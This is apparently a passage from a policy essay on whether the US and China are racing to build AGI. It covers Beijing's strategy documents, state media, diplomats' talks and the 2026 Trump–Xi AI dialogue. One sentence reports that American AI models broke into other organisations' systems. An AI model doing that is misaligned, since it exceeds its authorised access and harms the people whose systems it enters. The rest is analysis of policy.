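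This history shows that the story was useful to the people who told it, but not that they invented the rivalry. China's 2017 plan was real, and in the same year Trump's National Security Strategy described China as a power trying to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. A trade war and the restrictions on Huawei followed. Officials with these worries would probably have seen any important new technology as a contest with China, even if no AI company had lobbied them.

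Ó hÉigeartaigh has a stronger case when he doubts that China is racing to build AGI first. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. So he disagrees with the promoters largely about what China is doing now.

### What Beijing says and does

Chinese policy documents give little sign of a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries can use at once. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious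 state effort to build AGI would probably require.

Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, want to build AGI, but they have spent far less than their American rivals. The gap may be due to a shortage of chips and money as much as a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on huge amounts of computing would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. If American export controls caused part of the shortage, we can't infer much from China's restraint about what it would do without them.

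Chinese state media also use the language of a race when China is doing well. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, found that the state news agency Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 as putting China ahead of the United States. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", a statement that, like Xinhua's, suited Beijing at the time.

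Diplomats' behaviour is somewhat better evidence. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Sullivan thought Beijing saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. If he was right, Chinese officials were thinking about relative advantage, though not necessarily about AGI. Yet that November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

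As with the Soviet Union, outsiders rely mainly on public documents and on what diplomats tell foreigners. This evidence supports the judgment in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but it cannot rule out a secret programme or a change of mind.

American talk of an AI race could also help cause the race it describes. Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, DeepSeek trained a strong model on it, and American officials took the result as a reason for more controls. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 that Sacks attended, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening line had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. If the line made Chinese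 policy more like a race, that would be Barnesian performativity, but one participant's complaint is not enough evidence that it did.

### The talks of September and November 2026

Xi Jinping came to Washington on September 25, 2026, less than two weeks after Trump refused to slow development. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved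 in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

Nothing indicates that officials took the idea of talking to a rival from Armstrong and colleagues or from Aschenbrenner. Those who think models change policy can point out that Armstrong and colleagues advised such talks, and that Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal, though only once it was clear that the United States would win. But American companies had spent the late summer disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and fear of such incidents could have produced both the talks and the new warnings about racing.

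The talks count slightly against the view that Trump sincerely believes the winner takes everything, since he used that argument to oppose a slowdown and then negotiated with the rival he had named. But neither government announced a limit on how fast it would develop AI, so a government committed to racing could have agreed to everything they announced. The talks are also consistent with a real race, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles for years while each tried to protect the weapons it most wanted to keep.

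Events in 2026 are better evidence of whether race language constrains the people who use it than of whether race models moved policy. That spring, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for "schmoozing" with Chinese experts after he called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. By November, Bessent was publicly describing an AI agreement with China. Critics had used race language against an opposition senator, but it did not stop the administration from talking to Beijing.
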